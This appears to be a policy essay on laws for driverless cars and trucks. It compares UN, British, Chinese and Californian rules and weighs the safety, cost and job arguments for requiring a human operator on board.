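United Nations vehicle regulations apply in Europe, Japan and many other countries, but not in the United States. The first one on automated driving, adopted in 2020, covers Level 3 systems that keep a car in its lane. A person must stay in the driver's seat. After signaling that person to take over, the car must normally wait at least ten seconds before it begins to stop by itself, whereas a safety driver in Tempe or San Francisco had two or three seconds to take over.

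In January 2026, a UN expert group approved the text of a much broader regulation that also covers cars without a driver. It requires a safety case, an audited safety management system, tests, and monitoring once the cars are in use. A government approval authority judges the evidence, usually with help from a technical organisation it appoints. This is a stronger check than American self-certification, but the approval covers only the vehicle, and each country's traffic law still determines whether it may operate without a driver.

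Under Britain's Automated Vehicles Act 2024, ministers can authorise a car to drive itself only if it passes a test based on safety principles. Those principles must aim for self-driving cars to be at least as safe as "careful and competent" human drivers, which is a more demanding standard than matching the average driver. A company also needs an operator's licence to run cars with nobody in charge on board. The government plans to bring the full system into force in the second half of 2027 and has arranged for smaller pilots before then.

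Britain already allows the safety driver in a trial to be outside the car, provided that the driver can take control. California would treat the same test as driverless and first require 50,000 miles with somebody in the driver's seat. The British approach is more flexible, but it relies heavily on the connection between driver and car, and a remote driver can't feel that the car has run over something.

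The British act also makes the authorised company, not the person in the driver's seat, responsible for how the car drives itself. This removes the temptation to blame customers for failing to watch a car that the government has said they don't need to watch. It would not have protected Vasquez, because Uber's car was still experimental and she was supposed to supervise it.

In China, national ministries set the framework and city governments decide where driverless cars may operate. Under the transport ministry's 2023 guidelines, a robotaxi normally carries a driver or safety employee. If the city agrees, a fully automated robotaxi can operate in a designated area without staff on board, but the company must have at least one remote safety employee for every three cars. California's rules set no ratio and only require the company to explain how many remote assistants it needs.

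A fixed ratio of employees to cars guarantees some help when cars get stuck one at a time for unrelated reasons. It is much less useful when a shared fault stops many cars together, as in the 2026 robotaxi stoppage in Wuhan. With one employee for every three cars, two thirds of a stranded fleet would have to wait even if every employee started work immediately. A safety driver in each car could have moved it out of traffic at once if the manual controls still worked.

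## The dispute over a permanent human operator

California lets a company remove its safety driver once the DMV accepts its safety evidence. Labour unions and many legislators want somebody to stay aboard for much longer, especially in heavy trucks, partly for safety and partly to protect jobs. The difference matters because good enough evidence should end a safety rule but is no reason to end a rule that protects jobs.

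### California's two truck bills

In September 2023, the California legislature passed Assembly Bill 316, which would have required a "human safety operator" aboard automated vehicles of 10,001 pounds or more on public roads. The vote was 69 to 4 in the Assembly and 36 to 2 in the Senate, according to LegiScan's *CA AB316*. Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed the bill, and the legislature let the veto stand, although both majorities were large enough to override it. The next year, Assembly majority leader Cecilia Aguiar-Curry introduced a nearly identical bill, AB 2286. The Assembly voted 70 to 1 for it, according to Transport Topics' *California Gov. Newsom Again Vetoes Autonomous Truck Bill*, and Newsom vetoed it too.

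The Teamsters union sponsored the first bill, and highway safety advocates supported it (Los Angeles Times' *Newsom kills driverless truck safety bill, says he trusts the DMV* (2023)). San Francisco's Board of Supervisors, the League of California Cities and an association of highway patrol officers supported the second. Opponents of the second bill included Tesla, Volvo, the truck developers Aurora and Kodiak, and the World Blind Union.

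The two sides disagreed about whether the requirement was permanent. An industry association called AB 316 a "permanent ban" on automated trucks, according to Truckers News' *CA governor vetos bill requiring drivers in autonomous trucks*, while FleetOwner described both AB 316 and a second bill, AB 2286, as requiring an operator until at least 2030. The final text of the California Legislature's *Assembly Bill No. 2286* (2024) gave the DMV until 2030, or five years after testing began if that was later, to report on whether trucks still needed an operator. Legislators would then hold a hearing. The DMV could permit driverless commercial service at least a year after the hearing, but only if the legislature and the governor expressly agreed. If testing had begun in 2026, the DMV might not have issued a permit before 2032.

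The bill banned automated trucks only when nobody was aboard, but it set no expiry date. The requirement for a person aboard would have stayed in force if the legislature never paid for the report or never voted.

The bill also applied to testing, so no company could have tested a heavy truck without an operator in California before the DMV had to recommend whether to keep the requirement. The DMV would have had to rely on driverless miles from other states or on supervised miles, in which operators prevent some of the crashes that would reveal bad software. The legislature also wanted the DMV's report to summarise disengagements, a measure the DMV has since abandoned.

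AB 2286 required the operator to know how to drive the truck and shut it off, and to hold the right licence. It did not require the operator to sit in the driver's seat or watch the road, or require the company to check for either. An operator who looked at a phone as often as Vasquez did in Tempe could have met the bill's requirements.

In *AB 316 Veto Message*, Newsom (2023) called the first bill unnecessary because the DMV could already regulate heavy vehicles and suspend permits. In *AB 2286 Veto Message*, Newsom (2024) added that 35 jurisdictions had authorised tests of heavy automated vehicles and that California was the only state actively prohibiting them. By then, the DMV had published draft rules for trucks, and his office had failed to get its amendments into the second bill.

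Legislative staff doubted that the DMV deserved this trust. The California Assembly Committee on Transportation's *AB 316* (2023) lists robotaxis that stopped for hours until somebody removed them, one that drove into a construction zone, and one that drove away from a police stop at night without headlights. The DMV had not suspended a deployment permit over any of these incidents and often let companies expand within weeks. This was a good objection in 2023, but it is weaker now that the DMV can restrict permits and requires 500,000 supervised miles before a heavy truck drives alone.

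### Proposals for robotaxis and deliveries

Legislators have since proposed operators for other vehicles.

| Proposal | Vehicles that would need a human aboard | Last recorded status |
|---|---|---|
| California, AB 33 | Automated vehicles delivering goods to homes or businesses | Passed the Assembly in May 2025; inactive since September 2025 |
| Boston, Docket 1432 | Commercial automated vehicles, including robotaxis | In committee in October 2025, awaiting changes |
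| Massachusetts, Senate Bill 2393 | Automated vehicles carrying passengers or goods | Filed in January 2025 |

AB 33 refers to the risk of "unforeseen errors and failures" in complex algorithms. But it exempted deliveries of food for immediate consumption, according to Safety+Health's *California bill would require human operators in autonomous delivery vehicles*. The exemption is hard to explain on safety grounds, because a van is no safer for pedestrians when it carries food instead of parcels. The Teamsters, who represent many parcel drivers, backed the bill. LegiScan's *CA AB33* shows that a senator had the bill moved to the inactive file.

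Boston's proposal would bar robotaxis until the city had studied their effect on ride-share drivers' jobs, and would then require a human operator in each one (Bloomberg Government, *Boston Weighs Curbs on Driverless Taxis in Threat to Waymo*, 2025). According to Reason (2025), a magazine critical of the plan, an advisory committee with seats for the Teamsters and three other labour groups would recommend whether to allow the cars at all. Claims Journal reported that the wording could change substantially before becoming law.

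Franklin-Hodge, a city official, objected more narrowly that Waymo had not shown it could handle streets as complex as Boston's (GBH's *Driverless cars run into resistance at Boston City Council* (2025)). Waymo could address this by testing in Boston with safety drivers and publishing the results. But a permit rule that always requires an operator would keep driverless cars off the streets regardless of the results. Waymo's spokesman said the city would be banning driverless cars "based entirely on vibes" (The Daily Upside's *Will Boston Wage War on Waymo?*), which is unfair to Franklin-Hodge but a reasonable complaint about a rule with no condition for removing the operator.

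New York has required a licensed person in the car during tests. In January 2026, Governor Kathy Hochul proposed allowing driverless taxi services outside New York City, but she withdrew the plan the next month because it lacked support in the legislature.

A 2026 California bill sets requirements for remote assistants and for local technicians who deal with incidents, instead of putting someone in every vehicle, according to the California Senate Judiciary Committee's *SB 1246* (2026). The committee considered the bill in April.

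### The people aboard TuSimple's and Aurora's trucks

In April 2022, a TuSimple truck with a safety driver at the wheel suddenly veered left on a freeway in Tucson, Arizona, and hit a concrete barrier. Nobody was hurt. In an internal account, TuSimple blamed the people in the cab, who had switched the automation back on without restarting it properly. The truck then carried out a steering command that was about two and a half minutes old. The people in the cab made a mistake, but the software should have discarded such an old command and should not have engaged until it was ready.

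A safety driver has very little time to correct a swerve like this. A truck in the middle of a freeway lane has roughly half a metre to spare on each side. At 65 mph, a truck pointing two degrees off course moves sideways at about a metre per second, so it begins to leave its lane in half a second. A driver with both hands on the wheel might reduce the damage, but few people could react quickly enough to keep the truck in its lane.

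Aurora began driverless deliveries between Dallas and Houston in spring 2025. Within weeks, in May, it put an observer in the driver's seat because PACCAR, the truck's manufacturer, asked for one over concerns about prototype parts in the truck. Aurora said the truck did not need an observer to be safe and that its software would still do all the driving, including pulling over if something failed.

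Aurora's observer sat where a safety driver would and could reach the brake. After a breakdown, she could put out warning triangles or talk to the police. But Aurora did not rely on her to catch the software's mistakes, and someone without that duty is even less likely than a safety driver to react to a sudden swerve. PACCAR's request shows that a company with its own reputation at stake may want a person aboard even when the law doesn't require one, though it doesn't show that Aurora's software was unsafe. Aurora later announced plans to run trucks from another manufacturer, International, without observers from the second quarter of 2026.

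### Whether an operator makes a truck safer

Supporters of a mandate often start with the weight of trucks. Dave Cortese, who chaired the California Senate's transportation committee, said he did not want to meet an "80,000-pound unoccupied AV" while driving his own light vehicle (Streetsblog California's *Legislative Update* (2024)). At the same speed, such a truck has 20 times the kinetic energy of a 4,000-pound car, and 83% of the people killed in large-truck crashes are outside the truck. This is a good reason to demand stronger evidence before removing the driver, but it does not show that a driver would prevent the crash.

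The California Labor Federation makes a better argument about breakdowns. It says emergency workers can move a stalled robotaxi, but a stalled 80,000-pound truck would cause far worse havoc. A trained operator could drive the truck to the shoulder, take over if hackers seized control, or make decisions in an emergency. Legislative staff add that truck drivers carry fire extinguishers. An operator can do most of this without having watched the road beforehand, so automation complacency matters much less. Technicians stationed along the route could handle many breakdowns more cheaply, but they might arrive too late to put out a fire.

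The federation also warns that a truck braking suddenly on a freeway could cause a mass-casualty crash. An operator can do little to prevent this, because by the time she feels the truck brake, the driver behind may have no room to stop.

Another concern is rare events that nobody has tested. The California Assembly Committee on Transportation's *AB 2286* (2024) uses RAND's mileage calculation to argue that it may take decades to learn whether automated vehicles are safer than people. Waymo's record has since weakened that argument for robotaxis. But its cars have driven mostly on city streets, and their record is poor evidence of how a loaded truck would handle a burst tyre at 65 mph. Even 500,000 miles without a crash would show only that a truck crashes fewer than six times per million miles, by the rule of three.

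Opponents of the mandate reply that automated vehicles don't drink, take drugs or get distracted, so nobody should delay them (Streetsblog California's *Legislators Tackle AV, School Zone Safety* (2024)). The evidence is strong for robotaxis. Waymo claims to be "more than 10 times safer" than the average human driver, according to Axios' *Autonomous vehicles' blind spot* (2026). The independent figure of 81% fewer injury crashes means about five times safer, which is still a large benefit to give up.

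Automation has less room to improve on truck drivers than on car drivers. In 2020, investigators recorded a driver-related factor, such as speeding, for 32% of the truck drivers in fatal crashes, compared with 55% of the car drivers. In 63% of cases, the critical event was something else in the truck's lane or entering it. Automation might brake sooner than a person, but automatic emergency braking could provide some of that benefit with the driver still in the cab.

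Under a mandate, a truck with an operator would also keep whatever safety benefit the software provides, so the public would lose that benefit only if the cost of operators kept automated trucks off the road. This could well happen, because a trucking company would have to pay for both a driver and a machine that can do most of the driver's work. Labour accounts for roughly 40% of the cost of trucking, and limits on drivers' working hours would still force the truck to stop while the operator rested.

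The opponents' strongest safety argument is that people monitor reliable machines badly. A poor monitor is still better than none unless she causes crashes of her own, and some operators have. People in the cab triggered TuSimple's swerve, and Waymo's sleeping safety driver switched off software that may have been working well.

Suppose the software alone would crash once every million miles, and an operator prevents half of those crashes, or one every two million miles. If her mistaken takeovers also cause one crash every two million miles, she adds no safety. If engineers then make the software crash a tenth as often, she prevents one crash every 20 million miles, but her own mistakes don't necessarily become rarer. At some point the vehicle is safer without her. Nobody has measured where that point is for trucks.

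The cost of preventing a crash rises even faster as the cars improve. At $30 an hour and an average of 20 mph, an operator costs $1.5 million per million miles. In an immature robotaxi that would otherwise injure someone every 10,000 miles, an operator who prevents half of those crashes prevents 50 per million miles, at $30,000 each. Waymo's cars have 0.67 injury crashes per million miles. An operator who prevented half of those would cost about $4.5 million per crash prevented, and she would probably prevent fewer, because other drivers cause many of them. Requiring an operator is therefore a very good use of money early in testing but a poor one once a company has a record like Waymo's.

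### Injuries to test drivers

An operator can also get hurt. In 2026, TechCrunch reported on injury records from the federal Occupational Safety and Health Administration (OSHA). SlashGear's *Robotaxis Are Leaving Test Drivers Beaten, Battered And Bruised* gives a total of at least 24 injuries in 2024 and 2025 from sudden braking and swerving in Waymo's and Zoox's test vehicles. Engadget had reported "dozens" in 2025 alone, which seems too high.

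Transdev, which employs test drivers for Waymo, reported 11 injuries in 2025 in San Francisco, Los Angeles and Phoenix, most of them from hard braking. One driver in Phoenix could not work for more than 150 days after the car braked for no known reason (BGR's *Waymo And Zoox Robotaxi Test Drivers Left Injured From Self-Driving Cars*). Zoox drivers told TechCrunch that their cars were still braking too hard in July 2026, often for things the software had wrongly detected. Uber had delayed emergency braking in 2018 partly to prevent false alarms like these. Software that brakes more readily for possible pedestrians may also expose test drivers to more sudden stops.

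The records probably miss some injuries, because OSHA requires employers to report only certain cases. They cover workers but not passengers, and they don't give the hours or miles driven, so nobody can use them to calculate an injury rate or to tell whether the job is more dangerous than driving a taxi. They do show that supervising these cars can cause lasting injuries without a collision.

A permanent mandate would extend this risk from test fleets to every vehicle in service. Robotaxis often drive empty, and on each of those trips a required operator would be the only person in the vehicle exposed to a crash. About 17% of the people killed in large-truck crashes are inside the truck. Driverless trucks with empty cabs would avoid those deaths even if they crashed just as often.

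### The argument about jobs

AB 2286 named public safety and job security as its aims. Lorena Gonzalez Fletcher, then head of the California Labor Federation, estimated that removing drivers would eliminate a quarter of a million jobs in the state (Fortune (2023)). When opponents complained that the bill would stop them from cutting costs, Aguiar-Curry replied that those costs "are humans" (Office of Assemblymember Cecilia Aguiar-Curry (2024)).

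Even the Silicon Valley Leadership Group, which opposed AB 316, estimated in a study that full adoption could put about 461,000 long-distance drivers' jobs at risk. The group expected the losses to be gradual and thought those drivers could move to short-distance work, assuming companies did not automate that too. Legislative staff pointed out that 40% of the long-haul workers interviewed for another study lived in rural areas, which could make that move difficult.

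Losing a job is a serious harm even if the truck that replaces the driver is safer, so the unions don't need a safety argument to ask for protection. But a permanent operator is a strange way to provide it. Drivers would keep a wage, but they would spend hours watching a machine, and customers would pay for this on every trip whether or not it made anyone safer. Retraining and income support could help displaced drivers more directly. In his 2023 veto message, Newsom ordered the state's labour agency to develop recommendations with workers and industry, though a promise of recommendations is much less valuable to a driver than a job.

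Legislators could also limit how many driverless trucks enter service each year. Long-haul trucking companies have had annual turnover of nearly 100%, so a gradual change might let many drivers leave before being dismissed, although turnover also counts drivers who move to another trucking company. The limit would slow job losses openly, and the DMV could still use safety evidence to decide which trucks need an operator.
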